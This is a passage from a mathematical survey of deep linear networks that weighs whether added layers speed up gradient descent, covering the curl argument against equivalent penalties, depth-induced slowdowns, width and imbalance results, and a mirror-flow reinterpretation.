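∂F_2/∂w_1 = (N−1)‖w‖^{−2/N} w_2 − (2(N−1)/N) ‖w‖^{−2/N−2} w_1² w_2

∂F_1/∂w_2 = (2(N−1)/N) ‖w‖^{−2/N} w_2 − (2(N−1)/N) ‖w‖^{−2/N−2} w_1² w_2

The last terms are identical and cancel, which leaves

curl F = ((N−1)(N−2)/N) w_2 ‖w‖^{−2/N}

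For positive whole numbers N, the curl is zero everywhere only when N = 1 or N = 2. Its coefficient is 2/3 for N = 3 and 3/2 for N = 4. Integrating the curl over the half ring between the two half circles gives [2(N−1)(N−2)/(3N−2)] · (R^{3−2/N} − r^{3−2/N}), which agrees with the line integral in the proof.

It also helps to compare F with a similar field that is a gradient. The function ‖w‖^{2−2/N}(g·w), for constant g, has the gradient

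‖w‖^{2−2/N} (g + (2−2/N) proj_w g)

This field scales the whole step exactly as depth does, but it multiplies the component along w by 3−2/N, where depth multiplies it by N. The two multipliers are equal when N² − 3N + 2 = 0, so only for N = 1 or N = 2. For N = 3 they are 7/3 and 3. In the earlier example with w = (8, 0) and g = (1, 1), depth 3 turns the gradient into (48, 16), while this modified loss turns it into about (37, 16). For N = 10 the multipliers are 2.8 and 10. So a modified loss can come fairly close to the end-to-end rule at depth 3, at least in this simple case, but this particular one gets worse as layers are added. The theorem rules out an exact match, but it does not give a lower bound on the error of the best approximation.

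### The exception at depth 2

The result requires N > 2 because, as Arora and colleagues note in a footnote, it fails for two layers if the loss is linear. With L(w) = u·w for a fixed vector u, the gradient is u everywhere, and the two-layer field is the gradient of ‖w‖(u·w).

A linear loss has no minimum, so nobody would train on it. But the exception also includes an ordinary regression problem: the square loss with whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and scaled to the same size. Cohen and Razin show that this loss reduces to ½‖w − β‖² plus a constant, where β is the average of the label times the input. Its gradient is w − β. Putting this into the rule with N = 2 gives

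F(w) = ‖w‖(w − β) + ((w − β)·w) w/‖w‖

= 2‖w‖w − ‖w‖β − (β·w) w/‖w‖

Now consider the function

Φ(w) = (2/3)‖w‖³ − ‖w‖(β·w)

The gradient of the first term is 2‖w‖w. By the product rule, the gradient of the second is −‖w‖β − (β·w)w/‖w‖. So F is the gradient of Φ, and gradient flow on the plain model with the loss Φ follows the same path as gradient flow on a balanced two-layer network. As a numerical check, let β = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The plain gradient is (−1, 1) and its projection on w is (0, 1), so the end-to-end rule gives (−1, 2), as does the formula for ∇Φ.

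Φ has its minimum at β, as the original loss does. Unlike the original, it is also stationary at the origin, where it falls in the direction of β and rises in the opposite direction. Gradient descent on Φ therefore tends to stall near zero, as it does on the two-layer network. The penalty Φ − L isn't practical because computing it requires β, which is the solution to the regression problem.

How far does this exception extend? For a general smooth loss with Hessian H, the same calculation in two dimensions gives

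curl F = (N−1)‖w‖^{−2/N} [((N−2)/N)(g_1 w_2 − g_2 w_1) + ((Hw)_1 w_2 − (Hw)_2 w_1)]

At N = 2 the first term is zero. The second is zero when Hw is parallel to w, which always holds for the linear loss (H = 0) and the whitened square loss (H is the identity) but need not hold when the curvatures differ. In the earlier example with curvatures 100 and 1, the curl at depth 2 is 99 w_1 w_2/‖w‖, so no penalty gives the same updates as adding even one layer.

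Following the condition outwards from the origin along straight lines gives every exception among smooth losses. For N = 2, the exceptions are the losses of the form u·w + h(‖w‖), a linear function plus a function of the length of w. For N > 2, they are the losses that depend only on ‖w‖, which the theorem already excludes because their gradient at the origin is zero. The natural regression example for N = 2 is the whitened square loss, where depth cannot speed up training because gradient descent on the plain model already reaches β in one step with η = 1.

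The depth-2 exception also requires exact balance. Suppose the network is a vector layer times a scalar layer, s is the square of the scalar, and s exceeds the squared length of the vector layer by c. For the constant gradient (1, 0), the curl is −c w_2/(s(2s − c)), which is zero everywhere only if c = 0. With any imbalance, no penalty reproduces the two-layer updates, even for a linear loss, though the discrepancy is small once w is much larger than the imbalance.

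### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem covers every fixed function of w, including norms, smooth stand-ins for rank, functions that use the training data, like Φ − L above, and functions that replace the loss altogether. It also covers penalties that change during training, if the aim is to match F at every w, because the penalty at any single moment would then need F − ∇L as its gradient. The theorem also applies to training on random batches of examples. F is linear in the gradient, so the average of the end-to-end updates over all batches is the update for the full loss.

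Cohen and Razin extend the claim to models with several outputs. They write that "under mild conditions" no continuously differentiable function has the end-to-end field as its gradient, but they don't list the conditions. For two layers, those conditions have to exclude the whitened case above. For three or more layers, the extension follows from the single-output theorem. Choose a row in which the loss gradient is nonzero at W = 0, and consider only matrices W whose other rows are all zero. On these matrices, the chosen row of the end-to-end update is the single-output update for that row. If the full field were the gradient of a function f, then restricting f to these matrices would give a function whose gradient is the single-output field, contradicting the theorem.

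This result distinguishes depth less than it may seem to, because added penalties can't reproduce many much simpler preconditioners either. Suppose a quadratic loss has the Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and we give the second weight twice the learning rate of the first. The derivative of the resulting field is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, 4). This matrix isn't symmetric, so the field isn't the gradient of any function, and no added penalty can produce it. Unlike a fixed preconditioner, three or more layers give an asymmetric derivative even when the loss gradient is constant.

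### Routes that remain open

The most direct way to get the same updates without adding layers is to write the preconditioner into the algorithm. The theorem concerns plain gradient steps on a modified loss, so it doesn't rule this out. The end-to-end rule can be run directly on the plain model, as Arora and colleagues did in their gas-sensor experiment.

Another way is to change how distance is measured. Bah and colleagues do this when they describe the end-to-end flow as steepest descent on the original loss, with no penalty. Their result is compatible with the 2018 theorem, although they call it remarkable in view of that theorem. Their inner product includes the inverse of the preconditioner, so a line integral measured with it undoes the preconditioning and gives the integral of g, which is zero on every closed path, whereas the theorem's proof uses the ordinary Euclidean inner product.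 *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that for some other reparametrised models the appropriate distance comes from a single convex function, which makes the flow a mirror flow.

The theorem also doesn't apply when a penalty is combined with a different optimiser. Adam's steps, for example, depend on past gradients, so they need not be the gradient of any function, with or without a penalty. *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (Zhao, 2023) reports that a penalty used with Adam lets a single-layer model match deep linear networks on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. To give the same updates, the optimiser has to contribute something that changes during training. A fixed preconditioner Q would work only if Q^{−1}F were a gradient, but for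 a constant gradient in two dimensions with N > 2, the curl of Q^{−1}F is nonzero for every positive definite Q.

Matching F along a single training run is much easier than matching it everywhere. The loss falls steadily along the end-to-end flow, so the path of w never crosses itself and never forms the closed loop that the proof needs. For any finite stretch of such a path, one can construct a fixed function whose gradient equals F along it. The running integral of F gives the function's values on the path, and its slopes in the sideways directions can be chosen to match the rest of F. A penalty that changes with time is even easier to construct, since at each moment it can be a linear function of w whose gradient is the difference between F and ∇L at the current point. Neither construction helps speed up training, since both require knowing the path in advance.

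This matters for attempts to measure implicit regularisation from training runs. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fits the gradient of a candidate penalty to the part of each update that the loss gradient doesn't explain, using either one penalty for the whole run or a separate one for each step. A good fit to a linear network's path would not contradict the theorem, because the fitted penalty could still be wrong away from that path.

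In an early-stopping experiment, Rudoler and colleagues ran gradient descent on a linear regression with 1,000 examples and 10 features and stopped it before it converged. For each step, theory gives a different quadratic penalty whose minimiser is exactly the current weights. They then fitted a simpler penalty, with only a diagonal matrix, to one endpoint. It differed from the theoretical penalty, yet training with it produced the same final weights. Two different penalties can therefore lead to the same final weights, and neither needs to reproduce the steps that led there.

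Arora and colleagues proved that a penalty can't copy the updates that extra layers produce, but their theorem doesn't settle whether a penalty could match the number of steps. Its only assumptions about the loss concern the gradient near zero, and these hold both for the two-example ℓ_4 problem, where depth speeds up training, and for square-loss problems of the kind on which Saxe and colleagues found that depth slows it. A penalty might also speed up training through updates quite unlike those of a deep network, as weight decay can by lowering the condition number. Arora and colleagues therefore go further than their proof when they write in the 2018 abstract that it is "mathematically impossible to obtain the acceleration effect" of extra layers with a regulariser.

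## The view that depth slows training

Five years before the 2018 claim, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics of linear networks under the square loss in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They found that extra layers slow gradient descent, but that the slowdown stays bounded however many layers there are, as long as the initial weights are suitable. With other initial weights, including some that practitioners commonly use, the slowdown can grow without limit.

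### Exact dynamics for the square loss

Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs. The data then affect training only through one matrix, the sum over all examples of each output times its transposed input. The singular value decomposition of this matrix splits the task into modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its strength s is the corresponding singular value. Training is complete when the end-to-end matrix contains every mode at its full strength s.

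The exact solution needs starting layers whose singular vectors line up with one another and with the modes, so that no mode leaks into another on its way through the network. Each mode then behaves like a chain of N numbers a_1, ..., a_N with the loss ½(s − a_N ... a_1)². If these numbers start out equal, their product u follows

du/dt = N u^{2−2/N} (s − u)

The plain model has du/dt = s − u. Depth multiplies the right-hand side by Nu^{2−2/N}, which is the eigenvalue Nσ^{2−2/N} of the end-to-end preconditioner with σ = u.

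For N = 2 the solution is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a long time and then rises fast. Going from a small value ε to within ε of the target takes about (1/s) ln(s/ε) time, so a two-layer network learns strong modes first, whereas the plain model learns all modes at the same rate. Simulated two-layer networks that started from small random weights, without alignment, followed these curves reasonably well.

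Under gradient flow, depth looks like a benefit here. If u starts from the same value at every depth, the factor N shortens the training time towards zero as layers are added. But gradient descent has a largest stable step, and depth lowers it. At the minimum, a small change in any one of the N numbers changes the product by s^{1−1/N} times as much. The curvature in the steepest direction is the sum of the squares of these N sensitivities, which is N s^{2−2/N}, and nowhere on the way up from zero is it larger. If the learning rate is the inverse of this curvature and n counts steps, the equation becomes

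du/dn = (u/s)^{2−2/N} (s − u)

The first factor is below 1 until u reaches s. The plain model lacks this factor, so it is faster at every value of u before that point. Integrating the equation up to 99% of the target gives the times below, measured in steps. The equation assumes small steps, so only the ratios between depths matter.

| Depth | Start at 1% of the target | Start at 10% of the target |
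| --- | --- | --- |
| N = 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| N = 2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| N = 3 | 16 | 8.5 |
| N = 4 | 24 | 9.6 |
| N → ∞ | 108 | 16 |

Saxe and colleagues estimate that, when training starts at ε, an infinitely deep network lags a two-layer one by about s/ε of these units, which matches the difference of 99 in the first column. This is the modest slowdown that Arora and colleagues later cited, but it is modest only in that it is finite, and its size depends largely on ε.

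The experiments agree with the theory. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, using between 2 and 99 weight matrices and 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and started every mode at a strength of 0.001. For each depth they tried twenty learning rates and kept the fastest. The number of iterations needed levelled off as depth grew, and the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/N. The shallowest network had two weight matrices, so these runs don't compare deeper networks with the plain model.

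The same equations imply that depth slows training in a second way when a task has several modes. With whitened inputs, the plain model can reach the minimum in one step. In the deep network, the curvature at the minimum is N s^{2−2/N} for a mode of strength s, so it differs between modes, and the strongest mode limits the learning rate for all of them. If the strengths are 10 and 1, the condition number rises from 1 in the plain model to 10 for two layers, about 22 for three, and close to 100 for very deep networks. When the inputs are not whitened, the data also cause differences in curvature, which may add to those from depth or offset them.

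### The flat region around zero

The table keeps the starting value of the product fixed while depth grows. If the product of eight equal layers starts at 1% of a target of 1, each layer starts at 0.56, which is not small. Practitioners who initialise near zero fix the scale of the layers instead. If each of N layers starts at a small scale ε, the product starts at ε^N, so each added layer brings it closer to zero.

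Every layer's gradient contains the product of all the other layers, so near the origin it is of order ε^{N−1}. In the single-mode case, with all layers equal to a, the equation for one layer is da/dt = (s − a^N) a^{N−1}, which is close to s a^{N−1} while a is small. The time for a to grow from ε to about 1 is then:

- 1/s, up to a small correction, for N = 1;
- (1/s) ln(1/ε) for N = 2;
- (ε^{−(N−2)} − 1)/((N−2)s) for N ≥ 3.

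These times grow with 1/ε, like the escape times that Watanabe and colleagues derive for random starts. The jump between depths 2 and 3 comes from the shape of the loss at the origin. With two layers, the origin is a saddle point where the loss curves downwards in some directions, so a small displacement grows exponentially. With three or more layers, the second derivatives are also zero there, because each contains at least one other layer as a factor. Each additional layer makes the loss flat to a higher order, and growth is slower than exponential until the weights are sizeable.

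For ε = 0.01 and s = 1, the formula gives a time of about 170 billion for eight layers. The loss for eight layers has a curvature of 8 at the minimum, so gradient descent diverges there at any fixed learning rate above 0.25. At a stable rate, it needs hundreds of billions of steps to get away from the origin.

Arora and colleagues saw depth slow training in their own experiments. On the gas-sensor task with the ℓ_4 loss, they trained networks of depth 4 and 8 whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. The depth-4 network made no visible progress until about 65,000 iterations, and the depth-8 network had made none after 100,000. They tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5 for the depth-8 network, and training either diverged or failed to converge at every one. They call this the vanishing gradient problem and give it as the reason not to add as many layers as possible.

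Their remedy is to start each layer near the identity matrix, by adding 1 to the diagonal entries of the same small random weights. Both networks then made progress at once and converged faster than the single-layer model. The hidden layers had width 1, so a near-identity start sets each scalar layer to about 1 and both the first layer and the end-to-end vector to roughly (1, 0, ..., 0), far from the flat region. This answers the objection for one dataset and for a loss that favours depth. It doesn't remove the slowdown that the single-mode equation gives for the square loss, which persists even when the product starts at 10% of its target.

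### Shamir's theorem for one-dimensional networks

Starting away from zero doesn't help if training has to cross the flat region to reach the solution. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the number of iterations can then grow exponentially with depth. He studied networks in which every layer is a single number, trained on a loss f(w_N ... w_1).

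The theorem requires f to increase over all products p from −½ upwards and to have a clearly lower value somewhere below −½, so the solution lies at a negative product. Both (p + 1)², the square loss for an input of 1 and a label of −1, and the logistic loss log(1 + e^p) meet this condition. The mirror-image result holds for positive targets. For the plain model, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate minimises (p + 1)² in one step.

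Shamir proves the result for two kinds of initialisation. The first is Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that for scalar layers means independent random weights with mean zero and variance 1. He also assumes that the weights are not too likely to fall very close to zero and that their average absolute value, E|w|, is below 1. Gaussian and uniform weights satisfy both conditions. With probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in N, gradient descent then needs at least exp(Ω(N)) iterations, a number exponential in N, to come within a fixed distance of the lowest loss. This holds for every fixed learning rate up to a limit that grows exponentially with depth.

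The reason is that a product of many such weights is almost always tiny. With 50 layers, each weight's gradient contains a product of the other 49. For Gaussian weights E|w| is about 0.8, and since the weights are independent, the average size of that product is 0.8^49, or about 0.00002. The average of the squared product is still exactly 1, because a few rare draws give enormous products, so preserving the variance does not preserve the typical size. Most of the proof shows that the gradient stays exponentially small throughout a neighbourhood of the start, so gradient descent cannot step into a steeper region nearby. Because its steps are exponentially small, it needs exponentially many iterations to leave that neighbourhood.

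For the second kind of start, the weights are all close to 1, within a distance that shrinks as a power of N, and their product is about 1. The gradients are large enough at first for training to progress, but to reach a negative product, training must take the product through zero. All the weights fall together, and by the time each is around 0.75, a product of 49 of them is below one millionth. Progress almost stops until one weight crosses zero and the product changes sign. The other weights then grow again as training converges. For any learning rate below a constant, this slow middle phase also lasts at least exp(Ω(N)) iterations.

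For the square loss, Shamir adds an upper bound on the number of iterations that is exponential in N up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so the true number does grow roughly exponentially. At any fixed depth this number is a constant, and the theorem does not include figures for particular small depths. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, and Shamir notes that noise in the updates or adaptive step sizes might avoid the problem.

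The theorem contradicts any general claim that depth speeds up gradient descent, and Shamir himself contrasts it with the 2018 paper. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that depth speeds it up on some tasks. In the ℓ_4 example, one weight's growth lengthens the steps of another, which can't happen in the scalar setting because the end-to-end matrix has only one entry.

### What changes with matrices

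A vector or matrix can move between two values without passing through zero, so the one-dimensional argument need not apply. It does apply when the target and all the starting layers are diagonal, because the problem then splits into independent scalar problems. Shamir reports a related result by Bartlett and colleagues for layers that all start exactly at the identity. Gradient descent then converges in polynomial time if the target matrix is positive semidefinite, and never converges if it is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue. In that second case, the layers stay identical to one another, so they approach zero together along the corresponding eigenvector and none can cross zero before the others.

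To see what happens otherwise, Shamir trained networks of 25×25 matrices towards the target −I, the negative of the identity matrix. He used depths from 2 to 8, a learning rate of 0.001 and 50 runs for each setting, and stopped a run when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion iterations. The three starting schemes were:

- Xavier initialisation, with entries of variance 1/25;
- the identity plus random entries of variance 1/(25N);
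- the identity plus much smaller random entries, of variance 1/(25N)².

The iteration count grew exponentially with depth under the first and third schemes but not under the second, so the size of a random perturbation can determine whether a near-identity start works. Under gradient flow, a perturbed product must still pass through a singular matrix, because its determinant has to go from positive to −1. But only one of its 25 singular values needs to be zero at that point, and the gradient can remain large in the other directions.

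The target −I is unfavourable, and after experiments with other objectives, Shamir concluded that the exponential slowdown "is not particularly common". His result mainly shows that a proof of fast training must exclude one-dimensional layers, some targets, or some standard ways of initialising the weights.

### Random starts and width

The most natural of these assumptions is that the layers are wide. Consider a fixed vector passing through layers with h inputs and h outputs, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/h. Each layer multiplies the vector's squared length by the average of h squared standard Gaussians. When h = 1, a layer typically multiplies the length by about 0.53, and 50 layers shrink it by a factor of nearly 10^14. When h = 1,000, a layer typically shortens the vector by about 0.05%, and 50 layers shorten it by about 2.5%. The vector keeps most of its length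 if the width is large compared with the depth.

Simon Du and Wei Hu turned this into a theorem in 2019, in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, for the square loss and Gaussian initialisation. The required width is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the product of the depth, the rank of the data, the number of outputs and the cube of the data's condition number. Gradient descent then converges in a number of iterations that is proportional to the condition number and does not grow with depth. Gradient descent on the plain model has the same kind of dependence, so the theorem shows that enough width avoids the exponential penalty, but not that depth helps.

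Networks that seem wide can fall well short of the width requirement. In the MNIST runs of Saxe and colleagues, hidden layers had 1,000 units for 784 inputs and 10 outputs. With independent random weights, scaled to preserve the average size of the gradients, learning time still grew with depth. The product of many such layers preserves the length of a vector on average, but it does so by stretching a few directions enormously and shrinking nearly all the others. Gradients in the shrunken directions almost vanish before they reach the early layers.

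Random orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and so does a product of orthogonal matrices, so the singular values of the end-to-end matrix all start at 1. In the same experiment, learning time did not grow with depth when networks were initialised with orthogonal matrices. Layer-by-layer pretraining, in which each layer first learns to reproduce its input, did just as well. The advantage of both methods over ordinary random initialisation was modest at around six layers and grew with depth.

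Orthogonal initialisation doesn't avoid Shamir's obstacle in one dimension, though. An orthogonal 1×1 matrix is either 1 or −1, and Shamir points out that gradient descent on the square loss with small steps may never converge if the product of the initial weights has the wrong sign.

### Unbalanced layers

The flat region is a problem for layers that are all small. If one layer starts large and its neighbour small, their product can be near zero while the gradient is not. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, made this precise for two layers and the square loss. With scalar layers a and b and a target y, the loss is ½(y − ab)², and under gradient flow it falls at the relative rate

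2(a² + b²) = 2√(d² + 4(ab)²), where d = a² − b²

Gradient flow keeps d constant, so the rate never drops below 2|d|. If a = b = 0.01, the loss starts to fall at a rate of 0.0004. If a = 1 and b = 0, the product ab is also about zero, but the rate starts at 2 and increases as long as ab grows in size.

For matrices, Min and colleagues prove that the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2λΔt). Here λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix (without averaging over examples), and Δ measures the imbalance between the two layers in the relevant directions. If the layers have hidden width h and random entries of standard deviation 1/√h, Δ exceeds 1 with high probability once h is large enough, while the entries of the end-to-end matrix shrink as h grows. A wide two-layer network can therefore begin with an end-to-end matrix near zero and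 still train without a slow start.

This result is about gradient flow, so it applies to gradient descent with a fixed, small step. The scalar case shows that it need not hold at the largest stable step. At the minimum ab = y, the curvature of the loss is a² + b² = √(d² + 4y²), which is also the rate at which the error shrinks under gradient flow. With y = 1, raising the imbalance d from 0 to 10 makes convergence near the minimum about five times faster under the flow but lowers the largest stable step by the same factor, so gradient descent at that step converges no faster there.

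An imbalanced network does gain at the start, where a balanced one would be stuck. With an imbalance of d = 10, the factor a² + b² goes from 10 when the product is zero to about 10.2 at the minimum. Because this factor hardly changes, imbalance brings a slow network up to the speed of the plain model only by removing most of the preconditioning that was supposed to make depth useful. With real data, the guaranteed rate also depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the data, and the largest limits the step size, so the condition number of the data still matters.

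### Guarantees of convergence

Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen, Noah Golowich and Wei Hu proved in 2019 that gradient descent with finite steps converges to the global minimum in linear networks of any depth, for whitened data and the square loss. Their proof requires the layers to start approximately balanced and the end-to-end matrix to start closer to the target than the target's smallest singular value. The margin is that singular value minus the starting distance. As in Cohen and Razin's proof for gradient flow, the falling loss keeps the end-to-end matrix's smallest singular value above a fixed level, here the margin, so training cannot enter the flat region. Min and colleagues later showed that for two layers under gradient flow, a positive margin is enough for convergence, however unbalanced the layers are.

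A start near zero doesn't generally have a margin, because the distance from the zero matrix to the target is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which exceeds the smallest singular value whenever the target has two or more modes. With a single output there is only one mode, so about half of all small random starts, those that point slightly towards the target, have a positive margin. That margin is at most the length of the starting vector, so the guaranteed rate is tiny and compatible with the long escape times. Shamir similarly notes that standard initialisations don't generally satisfy the proof's assumptions.

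Guarantees for training on random batches came later and are weaker. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, proved that stochastic gradient descent on the square loss converges almost surely to the set of critical points, the points where the gradient is zero, at any depth from 2 upwards. The data need not be white, and the learning rate must shrink towards zero over training. The proof also needs a penalty on the layers,

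λ(½ Σ_j ‖W_j‖²)^β, with β ≥ N

which keeps the weights from running off to infinity. For a balanced single-output network, the mildest case β = N is a multiple of ‖w‖², so it amounts to an ordinary weight penalty on the end-to-end vector. Without the penalty, the question is still open.

This theorem does little to settle the dispute over speed. The origin is a critical point with or without the penalty, so convergence to the set of critical points doesn't rule out ending up there. Nguegnang and colleagues point to stronger results for gradient flow, which reaches a global minimum from almost every start under suitable conditions on the layer widths. But those starts include ones extremely close to the origin, from which an eight-layer network takes the hundreds of billions of steps computed above to reach a minimum.

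## The view that the effect can be had without depth

As long as the layers are balanced and the steps are small, the end-to-end rule describes everything that depth does to W. The rule depends only on W, the gradient and the number of layers N. Depth then looks like one way of implementing an optimiser, and anyone who wants its effect can apply the rule directly to the plain linear model.

### Running the rule on the plain model

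The gas-sensor experiment that Arora and colleagues ran in 2018 already produced the effect without depth. They ran it to check their derivation, but it supports using their hand-written rule in place of extra layers equally well, since a model with 128 weights and the modified update closely matched real networks with two or three layers. The experiment covers one dataset, one output and one small learning rate, so it doesn't show that the rule and the networks would still agree at larger rates.

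With a single output, the rule is easy to code. Each step needs the length of w and the projection of the gradient on w, which take two sums over the weights. Coding the rule directly also allows changes that the network does not. N can be fractional, and we can use only one of the rule's two effects. We can also set a minimum for the factor ‖w‖^{2−2/N}, which removes the slow start near zero.

The two-example ℓ_4 problem shows why the last option matters. The two-layer rule needed about 1,700 steps there to cut the error in the second weight to 0.1. If we drop the projection term and use the learning rate η‖w‖, the first weight moves half as fast for a given η, so η can double from 0.003 to 0.006 without overshoot. Once the first weight is near 10, the second has an effective learning rate of 0.06 rather than 0.03 and reaches the same error in about 840 steps. In this example the whole gain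 comes from a learning rate that rises as w grows, and the momentum-like projection term slows training by requiring a smaller η.

With several outputs, however, the rule needs fractional powers of WW^T and W^T W, which generally means computing a singular value decomposition at every step. A real extra layer needs only one more matrix multiplication in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. For a large matrix, the layered network may therefore run the same optimiser with less computation.

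### Depth as a choice of distance

The rule also has a more familiar form. A mirror flow starts from a convex function Φ, the potential, and moves the gradient of Φ instead of moving w itself:

d∇Φ(w)/dt = −g(w)

When Φ(w) = ½‖w‖², the gradient of Φ is w, and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. For other potentials, the chain rule gives dw/dt = −[∇²Φ(w)]^{−1} g, so the preconditioner is the inverse Hessian of Φ. Choosing Φ amounts to choosing how to measure distance between weight vectors.

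A balanced network with a single output fits this form, except that its speed varies. The calculation is short and works for any depth. Let the hidden layers have width 1, so that the first layer is a vector w_1 and the other N − 1 layers are numbers, which we take to be positive. Balance gives every layer the same length, which must be ‖w‖^{1/N}. The first layer is then

w_1 = ‖w‖^{1/N} (w/‖w‖)

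and the other layers multiply to ‖w‖^{(N−1)/N}. The gradient for the first layer is g times the product of the others, so

dw_1/dt = −‖w‖^{(N−1)/N} g

But w_1, written as a function of w, is exactly the gradient of

Φ(w) = (N/(N+1)) ‖w‖^{(N+1)/N}

Putting the two together gives

d∇Φ(w)/dt = −‖w‖^{(N−1)/N} g

This is a mirror flow with potential Φ, run at speed ‖w‖^{(N−1)/N}. The hidden widths don't affect the motion of w, so the result also holds for wider layers.

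The inverse Hessian of Φ multiplies the part of the gradient perpendicular to w by ‖w‖^{(N−1)/N} and the part along w by N times as much. For N = 3 and ‖w‖ = 8, these factors are 4 and 12. Multiplying both by the speed, which is 4, gives 16 and 48, the same factors as the end-to-end rule gave in the earlier example.

Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) introduced this technique, which they call time warping, in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* and applied it to two-layer networks. Rescaling time doesn't change the flow's path or endpoint, provided that the rescaled clock never stalls. The potential therefore determines the path of w for a given loss and starting point, and the speed determines when w reaches each point on it. For balanced layers they obtained the potential ‖w‖^{3/2}, which is the case N = 2 above up to a constant factor.

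The speed factor is necessary. A matrix that varies with w is the Hessian of some function only if differentiating entry (i, j) with respect to w_k gives the same result as differentiating entry (i, k) with respect to w_j. With two or more inputs, the inverse of the end-to-end preconditioner fails this test at every depth N above 1. Multiplying it by a power of ‖w‖ makes it pass only when the exponent is (N−1)/N.

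The theorem that no added penalty gives the same updates still holds, because a mirror flow keeps the original loss and changes how distance is measured. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, describe their two-layer version as turning that impossibility result into an existence result. The 2018 theorem covers N > 2 and their result covers N = 2, but the calculation above gives the same kind of existence result for every depth.

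They also prove that the flow converges for any convex loss with a minimiser and a locally Lipschitz gradient, if the loss is lower at the starting point than at the origin. The gap to the minimum at time t is at most D/(√r t), where D is the distance from the start to a solution, measured using Φ, and r is a lower bound on ‖w‖ that is at most half the starting length. If w starts at length 0.01 and the solution has length 1, this guarantee is at least 16 times weaker than the matching one for the plain model. Both guarantees are upper bounds on the gap, so they don't show which flow is faster.

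### What the potential determines

When a model has more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the potential Φ determines which one the flow reaches. Every gradient is a combination of the inputs, so the component of ∇Φ(w) outside their span stays constant. For a balanced network of depth N, the component of w outside the span is therefore multiplied by (‖w_end‖/‖w_start‖)^{(N−1)/N}.

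Suppose the only training example has input (1, 0) and label 1, and training starts from w = (0.006, 0.008). Every vector (1, v) fits the example. Gradient descent on the plain linear model leaves the second weight unchanged and ends at (1, 0.008). A two-layer model ends at about (1, 0.08) and a three-layer model at about (1, 0.17). Vega and colleagues derive the exact formula for two layers, which gives the same result. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the final second weight also goes to zero at every depth, but more slowly in deeper networks.

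Someone who wants these endpoints without layers can run mirror descent, the discrete version of mirror flow. With z = ∇Φ(w), each step is

z ← z − η ‖w‖^{(N−1)/N} g, then w = ‖z‖^{N−1} z

In terms of the network, a mirror descent step moves only the first layer and then sets every other layer to the first layer's new length. It closely matches gradient descent on the layers only when the steps are small. With N = 2, w = (1, 0), g = (0, −1) and η = 0.5, the layered network moves to (1, 0.5) and mirror descent to about (1.12, 0.56). At η = 0.1, the two differ by about 0.005 in the first weight.

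The method extends to some unbalanced networks. With one hidden unit, Azulay and colleagues find a potential for every start where the scalar layer is at least as large as the vector layer. As the imbalance grows, the potential approaches the ordinary squared distance from the starting point, which fits the earlier observation that a large scalar layer makes training more like plain gradient descent. With several unbalanced hidden units, each unit needs its own speed factor, so a single rescaling of time does not work for the whole network. *Get rich quick* (2024) extends the time-warping analysis in a study of unbalanced starts.

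Like depth, weight normalisation amounts to changing the distance and the time scale of gradient flow. It writes w as a length α times a direction v/‖v‖ and trains α and v separately. Vega and colleagues show that the result is a time-warped mirror flow. Its preconditioner leaves the part of the gradient along w unchanged and multiplies the part at right angles to w by ‖w‖²/‖v‖². With ‖w‖ = 8 and ‖v‖ = 1, the factors are 1 along w and 64 across it. Three balanced layers do the opposite, with a larger factor along w (48) than across it (16). An explicit potential makes both preferences visible and lets us choose something in between.

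### Why matrix products are harder

Li and colleagues give a general test for when a reparametrised model follows an ordinary mirror flow, with no speed factor. Each weight w_i is a function of the trained variables. The parametrisation is commuting if, for any two weights w_i and w_j, going uphill on w_i for a time s and then on w_j for a time t leads to the same variables as doing the two in reverse order. Under mild regularity conditions, gradient flow on a commuting parametrisation is a mirror flow. Its potential depends on the parametrisation and the starting point but not on the loss, and the result holds even if the loss changes during training.

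Parametrisations in which no two weights share a variable always pass. One example is w_i = u_i² − v_i², which describes a network whose layers are diagonal matrices. Products of full matrices generally fail, and a network with two inputs, one scalar layer a and one vector layer b shows why. Its weights are w_1 = ab_1 and w_2 = ab_2. The example starts from a = 1 and b = (1, 0), which is balanced, and moves uphill on each weight for a time of 0.69.

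| Order of moves | a | b | w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w_1 first, then w_2 | 2.5 | (2, 1.5) | (5, 3.75) |
| w_2 first, then w_1 | 2.31 | (2.19, 0.75) | (5.06, 1.73) |

Under a mirror flow, ∇Φ(w) adds up the gradients, so their order cannot matter. It does matter in the network, because early updates change a and b, which set the speed of later updates.

For full matrices, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow on a matrix written as UU^T can't in general be a mirror flow, whatever the potential. They also show that the parametrisation UV^T isn't commuting.

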